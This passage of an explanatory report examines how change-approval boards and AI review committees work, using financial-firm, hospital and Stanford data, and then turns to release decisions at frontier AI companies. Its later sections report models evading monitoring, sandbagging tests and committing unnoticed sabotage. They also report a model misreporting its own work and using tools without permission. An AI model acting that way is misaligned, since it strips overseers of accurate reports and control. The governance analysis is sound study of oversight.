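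Confounding of this kind could also hide a benefit. If organisations with boards have more fragile systems but no more failures than others, their boards may be preventing some. The same respondents also reported on both the approval process and the results, so a developer tired of weekly meetings may have judged both harshly. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* likewise associates effective change management with automation and less manual approval, but both companies sell automation software. A better test would randomly assign similar changes to a board or a colleague for review and count the failures.

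### A million changes at financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, analysed more than a million technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports an average of 35,000 changes per firm. That is about 140 every working day.

According to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, about 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes. These rates are not comparable with DORA's, because the FCA counted incidents in firms' data while DORA asked people to estimate how many changes degraded the service and needed a fix.

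Even at a low rate, changes caused 13,767 incidents, 14% of which affected customers. Changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of the high-severity ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021).

The law firm HSF Kramer (2021) reports that change advisory boards (CABs) approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none all year. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) questioned whether CABs were an effective check. Most firms said they were confident in their ability to assess and approve major changes, but Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) suggests they probably overrated themselves.

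### What a 90% approval rate means

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If eight in every 100 major requests would cause an incident, a board that predicted every incident correctly would still approve 92. Teams may also fix their plans before the meeting because they expect hard questions, as some IRB applicants do. A board that refuses nothing may still postpone changes or ask for more tests.

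But boards may also have had too little time to examine each change closely. The FCA's figures imply about 68,000 major changes in the sample, or roughly 50 per firm each week. A board that met for two hours a week and discussed them all would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

According to Simmons & Simmons, the FCA suggested that boards might be acting as "flight control", which would mean they schedule changes more than they check them. Scheduling could be quite valuable, because the most consistent threat to a successful change in the review was dependence on other projects (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021). If the database team and the pharmacy team both plan work for Saturday night, a board that sees both requests can notice the clash, while a colleague checking the database code probably can't. The danger is that everyone assumes the board has also checked the code.

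A firm could find out what its board does by counting the requests that changed between submission and approval and recording why. It could also submit a test request with a rollback plan that can't work and see whether anyone objects.

The low failure rate for emergency changes, which often skip the usual review, may not mean that boards add little. The FCA thought staff might take more care in an emergency. It also pointed out that an incident is often already open when staff make an emergency change, so they may not record a failed repair as a new incident.

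Firms had fewer failures if they had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year, relied less on old technology, spent more of their technology budget on change, and made smaller, more frequent releases. Moyle and colleagues note that many of these factors occur together. Firms that released often also used more cloud services and less old technology, so nobody can tell from the review how much the frequent releases helped.

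Firms with established governance did better in the review, so it is not an argument against oversight. It only partly supports DORA's alternative. The FCA criticised firms for relying heavily on manual work, including manual tests and peer review, because people make mistakes. This is a stronger case for automated tests than for peer review.

### Code written by AI

DORA's 2019 survey predates the AI tools that now write much of the code at many companies. DORA's 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). It found that AI use was associated with faster delivery, but often also with lower stability (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). TechTarget reported that, of these two findings, only the gain in speed was new.

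DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking AI-written code. It advises organisations to expand testing and change approval as the amount of code grows, but it is a guide to estimating costs and benefits, so it adds no new evidence about boards. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and the company changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll changes back in response, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

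Anthropic went from about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, according to Coelho's (2026) interview *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*. A board that spent one minute on each change would need 500 hours of meetings a day. Peer review at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, so the volume is a problem for DORA's alternative as well as for boards. Companies can let AI models review the code, and Meta has automated part of its product-risk review, but a model that checks its own code may repeat its mistakes.

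Nobody can easily repeat the 2019 comparison to see whether it still holds. RedMonk reports that DORA dropped its low-to-elite groups in 2025, and according to the interview in Coelho's newsletter, Google will no longer run the annual survey.

### Which AI changes suit light approval

The case against boards assumes that changes are small, that their failures show quickly and that the team can undo them. The harm from a fault that gets past review is roughly:

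harm per day × (days until someone notices + days to undo the change)

Teams that DORA rates as elite typically restore service in less than an hour, so a missed fault usually does little harm. Weekly advisory board meetings would delay every change to prevent a few brief failures.

An update to the drafting tool's prompt, the written instructions that the hospital gives the model, meets some of these conditions. It is small, and staff can restore the old prompt in minutes. They would notice an obvious fault, such as every reply coming out in French, the same morning. But if the new prompt made one reply in 1,000 dangerous, the first dangerous reply would come after about 18 days on average, at 20,000 replies a year. If staff took 60 days to notice the problem, the tool would have drafted about three dangerous replies by then.

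The right level of approval therefore depends on the particular change:

| Change | Can the organisation undo it? | When would failures show? | Reasonable approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new greeting in each reply | Yes, in minutes | Mostly the same day | A colleague and automated tests |
| New instructions for questions about drugs | Yes, except for messages already sent | Perhaps after weeks | A colleague, a pharmacist, more tests and a trial in one clinic |
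| A new model from the vendor | Only if the vendor still offers the old one | Some at once, others after months | The committee, after seeing test results |
| Publication of a model's weights | No | Possibly after years | A full review before publication |

The new vendor model is a particular problem because the hospital may not hear about it. Third parties caused 18% of the incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, about a fifth of them through technology changes. Yet most firms in the FCA's sample did not track third-party changes. Moyle and colleagues advise firms to include a right to oversee such changes in their contracts. A hospital could ask for advance notice of a new model, time to test it and the option of keeping the old one for a while.

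Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so finding a fault quickly does much less to limit the harm. A developer can first offer the model to a few users on its own servers, but it will learn only about dangers that appear during the trial and on those servers. Waiting a month for a thorough review does little harm compared with a serious mistake that nobody can reverse. This is a reason for more careful review, but neither DORA nor the FCA offers evidence that a large board would provide it.

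A hospital committee could let a colleague and automated tests check most prompt updates, and spend its time choosing the tests and deciding who may switch the tool off. But the length of an edit is a poor guide to its risk. Deleting "always mention warning symptoms", for example, removes only four words. The hospital might therefore require a pharmacist to review any edit, however short, that affects drugs, symptoms or urgent messages.

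## Interviews and surveys on AI review boards

Nobody appears to have published operating records for AI review boards on the scale of the FCA's data on a million software changes. Researchers have mostly interviewed or surveyed the people who sit on these boards or submit work to them. The answers are fairly informative about how the boards operate, but much less so about which risks they catch.

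### Eight boards in 2023

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI at companies, universities, government bodies and non-profits. The interviews took place between July and September 2023, and only three of the interviewees discussed using generative AI, so the results are best read as history. Eight interviewees had a review board at their organisation:

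| Sector | Who decides | When the board meets |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Majority vote | When a release is due |
| Health | Unanimous vote | Monthly |
| Health | The two co-chairs | Monthly, with other work in writing |
| Health | Board only advises | Works in writing |
| Finance (two boards) | Consensus | Work in writing |
| Technology | Board only advises | When a release is due |
| Government | Board only advises | Quarterly |

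Five of the eight boards could therefore approve or stop a system, but their decision rules differed greatly. On the board that needs a unanimous vote, any one member can in effect block approval. Where the co-chairs decide, the other members are in effect advisers.

Board size is just as hard to determine. The technology company required only two people, one with a technical background and one who understood technology's social effects. Two interviewees had boards of 12 or more, which assigned each review to a subgroup of three or four. A board of 12 that splits into three groups of four can review three tools at once, but each tool gets only four reviewers. By the earlier calculation, this lowers the chance that somebody notices a flaw from 99% to 76%. If the board has one pharmacist and the chair assigns the groups at random, two-thirds of the tools will go to a group without the pharmacist.

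Five boards relied on volunteers. Two interviewees had more volunteers than they needed, while another struggled to get reviews on time because members put their main jobs first.

Approval times varied widely. At one financial firm, low-risk systems could get almost instant approval, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. One health interviewee said that approval could take more than a year for a tool that worked inside patients' electronic records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. During a review that long, a newer version of the product may replace the one the board is testing.

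Almost none of the interviewees could say what a successful board would look like. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, which are measures of activity. One financial firm looked for an absence of public failures, but a careless board can also achieve this when harms are rare. One health board counted the problems it caught before deployment, which is much closer to what an organisation needs to know, although a board can raise the count by objecting to trivial things. One interviewee said that people who worked on responsible AI were often among the first to lose their jobs, because the usual performance measures did not show the failures they had prevented.

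Hadley and colleagues suggest that review boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. The interviews show that practitioners like the idea. Seven of the nine who had no board thought one would be promising, and the only one who disagreed worked at a small organisation. But nobody counted what the boards had missed, and the researchers recruited some interviewees at a conference on fairness and accountability, where one would expect to meet supporters.

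### One person who decides

Four of the 17 interviewees worked at organisations where one person, such as a chief AI officer or chief data officer, had the power to approve algorithms. They saw the main benefits as quick decisions and clear responsibility. Interviewees also said that one person may know too little about some subjects, have too much work or have a conflict of interest. They added that decisions depend heavily on that person's personality and can be made without anyone else's opinion, and that the arrangement can break down when the person leaves.

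A committee helps with most of these problems, but volunteers with other jobs can be overworked too. A committee also doesn't remove a conflict of interest if most of its members report to the executive who wants the tool.

Three of the four organisations had both a board and a single decision-maker. At the government organisation, the board only advised. This combination lets many people look for risks while one person weighs them and answers for the result. A pharmacist who finds a flaw has to persuade one person instead of a majority. But that person may want the tool too much to listen, as Thiokol's managers showed when they overruled their engineers before the Challenger launch. A written reply to every objection would at least leave a record of the reasons.

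Many organisations once had no AI review board. Hadley and colleagues cite a 2022 report in which 56% of more than 850 organisations relied entirely on a chief data officer or someone in a similar role to keep their AI responsible. US hospitals have since moved towards sharing this responsibility. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55% of hospitals that used predictive AI named a senior executive as accountable for evaluating it, and 66% named a dedicated committee or task force. Some hospitals must have named both, since the percentages add up to more than 100%.

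### How large AI ethics boards were

Technology companies have also set up ethics boards, which usually advise on a company's general conduct. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the sizes of several. Meta's Oversight Board had 22 members and Microsoft's AETHER Committee had 20. Axon, which makes Tasers, had a board of 11 and later replaced it with a council of 11 in the United States and 7 in Britain. Google's advisory council had 8.

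Few of these groups reviewed deployments in the ordinary sense. Meta's board ruled on Facebook and Instagram posts, and it was the only one whose decisions bound its company. None had the power over model releases that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. Companies chose sizes they thought manageable, without testing which size caught the most risks.

Schuett and colleagues give arguments for both larger and smaller boards. A larger board can handle more cases in more detail and can be more diverse, which they think makes it more likely to identify unprecedented risks. Members of a smaller board can discuss and agree more easily and get to know one another better. It may also be hard to find twenty qualified people for a larger board. But one member's conflict of interest does more damage on a small board. On a panel of three, for example, the head of the department that wants the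 drafting tool would hold a third of the votes.

The interviews and surveys suggest that a board should grow with its workload. This makes sense for a board that would otherwise fall behind, but it does not make each review more thorough. If a company doubles both its board and its number of reviews, it has no more people reviewing each case than before.

Two of the boards failed for reasons that had little to do with size. Google closed its eight-member council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. Nine of the 11 members of Axon's first board resigned in 2022, when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

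### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has published much more detail about one review process, although it covers research proposals rather than finished systems. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of the Ethics and Society Review. IRBs often decline to review AI research whose risks fall on people outside the study, so Stanford's process reviews that research. Its main leverage is funding, because researchers who win a grant from the university's AI institute cannot receive the money until they complete the review.

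1. Applicants write a statement, usually of a page or more. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain what researchers in their field should do about these risks and how their own design does it.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund on their scientific merits.
3. At least two academics read each of these. One knows the general field and the other brings a different perspective, perhaps from philosophy or history.
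4. Each reader writes comments and scores their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the score.
5. The whole panel, apparently 15 people that year, meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must respond.

The organisers added the part about design after early applicants named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely. The revised instructions required applicants to say what they would do about the risks they named.

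The panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, but eventually supported all 41. One large proposal was for AI tutors that would keep students engaged. The panel pointed out that the system might learn to focus on the students who were easiest to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to work with experts in educational equity and to test the system with diverse groups.

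On 26 of the 35 small proposals, readers raised at least one risk that the applicants had not mentioned. The table shows how many proposals raised each of the main kinds:

| Risk | In the applicants' statement | Added by the readers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or users | 18 | 6 |
| Leaving out people whom the project affects | 13 | 8 |
| Deliberate misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
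| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Malfunction or user error | 2 | 4 |

Outsiders evidently noticed things that the applicants had left out, especially harm to particular groups. Two readers also appear to be better than one. On nine proposals, one of the two readers had nothing to add, so a hospital that used a single reader might sometimes learn nothing from the review.

However, nobody checked whether the new risks were real or whether the changes reduced them. The panel's readers had also raised new risks on 18 of the 25 small proposals that it passed straight away, but it did not require those applicants to respond. Some of these risks may have been minor, but any serious ones that nobody acted on were misses.

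All the applicants who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. One engineer said one team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want the panel to catch it overlooking something obvious. However, the survey covered 23 of the 35 projects, and a few researchers said they had applied partly because of the ethics review, so the group was probably more enthusiastic than most.

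Their main complaint was that the instructions were too vague. One engineer said it was very difficult to poke holes in your own story and asked for specific questions. Grant applicants have had the same trouble. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe a UK funder that asked nanoscience researchers to list their projects' risks. Most named fairly minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. The applicants who looked further had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

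Stanford later gave applicants a template for the statement, with questions such as what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions in use, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. By then the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Malfunctions came up in 34%, compared with at most 17% of the small proposals in the first year, even counting user error. The template's question may have prompted people to think about malfunctions, which would fit the fault-tree experiments. But the projects had also changed, and the researchers may have classified risks differently by 2024.

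### Who sits on hospital committees

CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has a committee of 25 people from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and its religious mission, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). The committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, and the system has 260 AI tools in use. If every other proposal had become one of those tools, the rejection rate would be about 6%, similar to that of the change advisory boards at British financial firms. Neither rate alone can show how careful the reviews were. But the committee members do seem able to refuse a supplier. CommonSpirit dropped a company that sold software for transcribing consultations when the company could not meet its requirements on patient data.

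A committee of 25 takes a lot of staff time. If every member spent ten minutes a year on each of 260 tools, the committee would use about 1,080 hours a year. Groups of four would need about 170 hours.

North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont, has the fast track for administrative tools. According to Batchelder and Dale's *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, its committee began when physicians asked whether patients had to consent before software recorded their appointments. The members come from clinical care, IT, operations, compliance and medical ethics. Some are keen on AI, and others had hardly used it. Batchelder and Dale say the newcomers have proved useful because they ask basic questions, such as how a tool would work on an ordinary day and what could go wrong. Dale co-chairs the committee and Batchelder is a consultant, so neither is a neutral judge of it, but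 the observation is plausible and the idea is easy to copy.

Senior people are much better represented than nurses or patients. HealthLeaders describes one health system whose advisory committee includes its chief information, chief health information, chief research information and chief data analytics officers. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* reports a survey of 36 US medical research centres, many of which also answered for an affiliated hospital. Senior leaders took part in decisions about generative AI at 94.4% of the centres, while nurses, patients and community representatives took part significantly less often.

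This could lead boards to miss problems. At Intermountain Health, a hospital system based in Utah, an AI tool read a nurse's note about housekeeping staff preparing a room and reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A nurse would probably spot that mistake faster than a chief data analytics officer. Patients and their families often notice harm early, but Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, notes that they usually can't see the AI tools that hospitals use, which makes it harder for them to report problems after launch. They also seldom take part in the decision to deploy a tool.

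Members of mixed committees tend to value having a range of professions. In interviews reported in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, members of Tanzanian research ethics committees said that including priests, social workers, pharmacists and nurses helped them review AI studies more fully. Some also complained that higher authorities interfered in approvals and delayed them. We can't tell from these interviews how many risks the extra professions caught.

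The published advice on membership has a similar weakness. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 systematic review, identified 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems, but only six of the documents came from primary studies. A British radiologist interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said that many hospital trusts had no AI committee and did not know who should be on one.

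### What hospitals check and skip

Chang and colleagues give the broadest picture of what US hospitals check. They used a 2024 survey that about half of the country's non-federal acute care hospitals answered. It covered predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of readmission, and not tools that draft text. Among the hospitals that used predictive AI:

| Check | At least some models | Most or all models | Respondent didn't know |
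|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they skipped these checks altogether. The last column is more worrying, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models for bias, a committee member probably doesn't either. The survey also didn't measure how good the tests were.

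More hospitals now have some form of AI governance, but it may exist mainly on paper. In a 2025 survey of health-system finance chiefs, 70% said they had some, up from 41% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. Later that year Black Book, a market-research firm, surveyed 182 hospital leaders. Advisory Board (2025) reports that only 29% had policies in force for listing AI models, tracing their origins and signing them off, and 22% could produce a full record of their AI decisions within 30 days. Four in five found it hard to verify vendors' claims without formal governance. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the 70% and 29% figures are only roughly comparable.

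Some tools never reach a committee. The clinical AI committee at UW Health in Wisconsin tests models on the hospital's own data. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* explains that the committee doesn't review financial models with no clear link to patient care. The committee may also exempt an FDA-approved product if its performance is well understood and the hospital can't modify it. These exceptions save time, but someone has to notice if a department later uses a payment model to decide whom to call about an appointment.

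A more common gap involves software the hospital already owns. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that new AI products go to a committee, while AI features a vendor switches on inside existing business software do not. It adds that health systems have much weaker answers when asked who checks a tool eighteen months after launch. North Country's committee does try to track embedded features, and the hospital expects many new AI functions when it moves to Epic's records system in the spring of 2027.

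Hospitals can also approve a tool quickly without a standing AI committee. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, a hospital's ethics committee classed a new language-model tool as a practice study, so it could go live without a formal trial protocol. The medical leadership then jointly approved it. Before launch, the staff demonstrated the tool in a one-hour review session. Physicians from several specialties had worked on it throughout development, so they had earlier chances to find faults, but they were also judging something they had helped to build.

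### Seven committees or one broad one

Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription*, a commentary from January 2026, criticizes a consulting firm's advice to set up at least seven bodies to oversee AI, including a governance committee, an ethics committee and a team to protect the company's reputation. It argues that each body adds a delay and another chance to block the project. It also argues that responsibility is spread so thinly that members assume somebody else has done the careful review, and a company can end up with many documents and no real scrutiny.

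If seven bodies each meet once a month and each must finish with a proposal before the next can consider it, the proposal will wait about two weeks for each meeting, or three and a half months in total. If it could go to all seven at once, it would usually have been to every meeting in a little under a month. The organisation could therefore avoid most of the delay without closing any committees. Some of the seven, such as the one that reviews tools already in use, would also do most of their work after launch, so probably fewer than seven could veto a proposal before then.

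Seven vetoes would catch more flaws than one, but they would also hold up more harmless tools. If each body has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw and a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless tool, as in the earlier examples, seven independent bodies together catch 92% of flaws and hold up 30% of harmless tools. For the seven to catch fewer flaws than one careful body, each one's chance of noticing would have to fall from 30% to below 5%. The commentary offers no data showing such a steep drop. The drop is more plausible if all seven read the same summary and each assumes that another has tested the tool.

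In the survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where the staff who use a model, the risk managers and the internal auditors each check it. Four groups that are all accountable for the same evaluation could more easily leave it to one another than the groups in banking, which each have a different job.

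The case for broad membership is compatible with much of this criticism. Nurses, pharmacists and patients can supply knowledge that executives lack by serving on one committee, without each group needing its own. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes a subpanel structure in which IT experts, for example, might lead the monitoring while the executive committee remains in charge.

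Intermountain has no separate AI committee. It added AI to the duties of every existing committee of its governing board, and teams from several professions approve tools in their own areas. The American Hospital Association reports that these teams aim to decide within 30 days, but not how often they do. Intermountain may have as many bodies as the consulting firm recommended, but if each tool needs approval from only one of them, the others can't veto it. However, nobody may notice when two areas buy tools that conflict, or when one team is much more lenient than the rest.

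The commentary acknowledges that organizations in health care and finance may want some deliberate friction. A hospital considering the drafting tool could ask a broad group for written concerns, due on the same day, and name one person who must answer every concern and sign the decision.

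## Release decisions at frontier AI companies

OpenAI also lets a group look for risks while one person decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps for its most capable models:

1. Staff test the model and report on what it can do and how well its safeguards work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reads the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.
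3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision.
4. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The framework doesn't set the advisory group's size. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. The company's leaders can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so one member's objection can't stop a release. But employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so they could find out if the chief executive overruled it.

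The group must decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework's three tracked sources of such harm are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold for severe risk. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and it adds manipulation and loss of control as risk categories. A danger that might kill 500 people counts as severe under this document but not under the other. OpenAI says it deals with lesser harms in other ways, but a reviewer still needs to know which definition applies.

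### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board committee is a small panel. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) names four members: Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee still had four members in November 2025 (O'Brien, 2025), and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change since. It became more independent of management in 2024, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it.

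Descriptions of the committee's power differ. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. O'Brien says the committee can halt releases, while Kolter said it could "request delays". A request is much weaker than a veto if the chief executive can decline it, although the board's right to reverse decisions gives the committee some leverage.

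Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has said that the committee reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, a 2024 model, but has not said that it asked for changes. A committee that never uses its power may still make staff more careful, as IRBs do when applicants fix problems in advance, or it could be a formality. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told the Associated Press that nobody outside the company yet knew whether OpenAI's safety commitments would matter in practice.

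OpenAI does not appear to have published the committee's voting rule, so outsiders can't tell whether one member's objection would be enough to delay a release.

The four members know a good deal about machine learning, cybersecurity, running companies and law. Kolter's concerns also include biological weapons and the effects of chatbots on mental health, but none of the members is known mainly for work on either. They can ask OpenAI's specialists, but then they rely on the company whose decision they are checking.

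### What the committee hears

The company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. If staff find 80% of a model's serious flaws and the briefing mentions 90% of those, the committee learns of 72% of the serious flaws. Adding eight members would not raise that share unless they had their own sources of information.

An incident involving an earlier OpenAI board shows why directors should ask for original documents. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Hagey, 2025) reports that in 2022 Altman told the board that a joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. The IRB that accepted a false claim of FDA clearance could also have avoided its mistake by asking for the paperwork.

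How the company organises the people who produce the evidence also matters. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody disputes that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Specialists probably understand each subject better than generalists would. But they could miss a risk that spans two subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to steal data on a dangerous virus, so somebody has to look for such combinations.

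Employees who find a risk must also be willing to report it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the board committee and the advisory group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. The three are not neutral, and they reject the rumours about why they lost their jobs. But even modest fear could keep a problem from reaching the committee. If five researchers notice a problem and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it, the committee has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each researcher's chance to 10%, the committee's chance falls to 41%.

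Outside investigators could make the committee less dependent on the company's own account. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that the independent research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The dismissed researchers had urged OpenAI to keep working with METR. Investigators with access to the models can run tests that four directors reading a briefing can't, and they don't need a vote to do so.

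### Who decides at the other companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta also left release decisions to insiders in the safety policies they had in force in 2025:

| Company | Who makes the decision | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough |
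| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Whether the safety argument is adequate for each dangerous capability the model has reached |
| Microsoft | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and whether the benefits outweigh what remains |
| Meta | A leadership team | Whether the remaining risk of catastrophic harm is low enough for release |

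All of these people can refuse a release, but only Anthropic's policy makes clear how many there are. It assigns releases to two officials, who must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, of their decision. None of the policies gives an outsider a vote on a particular model.

Microsoft's question differs from the others because it includes the model's benefits. A very useful model could pass with a risk that would rule out a less useful one. This is sensible if the same people weigh the benefits and risks carefully, but the benefits of a new product are usually much easier to describe than a harm that has never happened.

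METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies share plans for internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development. Companies revise the policies periodically, so the people and questions in the table can change without a new law.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI told Axios on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI therefore put the burden of proof on safety, acting before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. With the right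 tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. It also says that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that point. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on August 18. The people assessing Astra may therefore have had to set the standard while judging the model against it, which makes it easier to choose a standard the model can meet.

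OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra kept to its authorised tasks better than the previous model but was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI still released Astra on the same day it published the system card. It added monitoring to all external uses in which the model can operate tools.

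OpenAI had found this risk and had to judge whether it was acceptable. A larger group might have weighed the risk differently, but it would not have been the first to notice it. Korbak and colleagues later argued that companies relying on monitoring should not pursue developments that make models even harder to monitor. A committee that included someone with that view would probably have argued longer about Astra and might have reached a different decision.

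### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and that Jain said the model had become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The cancelled model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks alone.

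Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain explained the decision publicly and OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It is still unclear whether Jain, Altman or the board committee made the decision, or whether anyone argued for release. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the result but called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions.

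This looks like a catch, since staff identified a problem and the company acted on it before release. The researchers deserve the credit for finding it through their tests, whatever the committee did afterwards. It is harder to estimate how much harm the cancellation prevented. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

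Having a previous model for comparison probably made the release decision easier. Reviewers can compare two test scores to see whether a new model is more deceptive than the last one, but deciding whether it is honest enough requires them to judge how much deception is tolerable. However, if both models have the same flaw, the new one will not look any worse.

Baronchelli said that tests of individual AI agents do not always predict how they will behave when they interact, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A committee asked whether GPT-6.1 Astra is safe might reasonably have a single assistant in mind, and would need to ask for different tests if a customer planned to run a thousand copies together.

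### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Eadicicco (2026) reported the announcement for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That Amodei announced the pause doesn't establish who decided on it, what evidence they had or whether anyone disagreed. Under the 2025 policy, Amodei and one other official would have decided on any single release, but pausing a whole class of models is a broader decision.

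The pause addresses whether the company should release any more models of this kind for now, a question that a committee reviewing one model at a time may never face. Each new model could be slightly more capable than the last and have reasonable safeguards, so that every release seems acceptable on its own even as the company's security staff fall further behind. Someone has to raise the question, and the natural time to do so is outside the review of a product that a team has spent months preparing.

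A pause in general release doesn't necessarily stop a company from training new models or using them internally, and some of the recent harm happened at that stage.

### Tests outside the board's view

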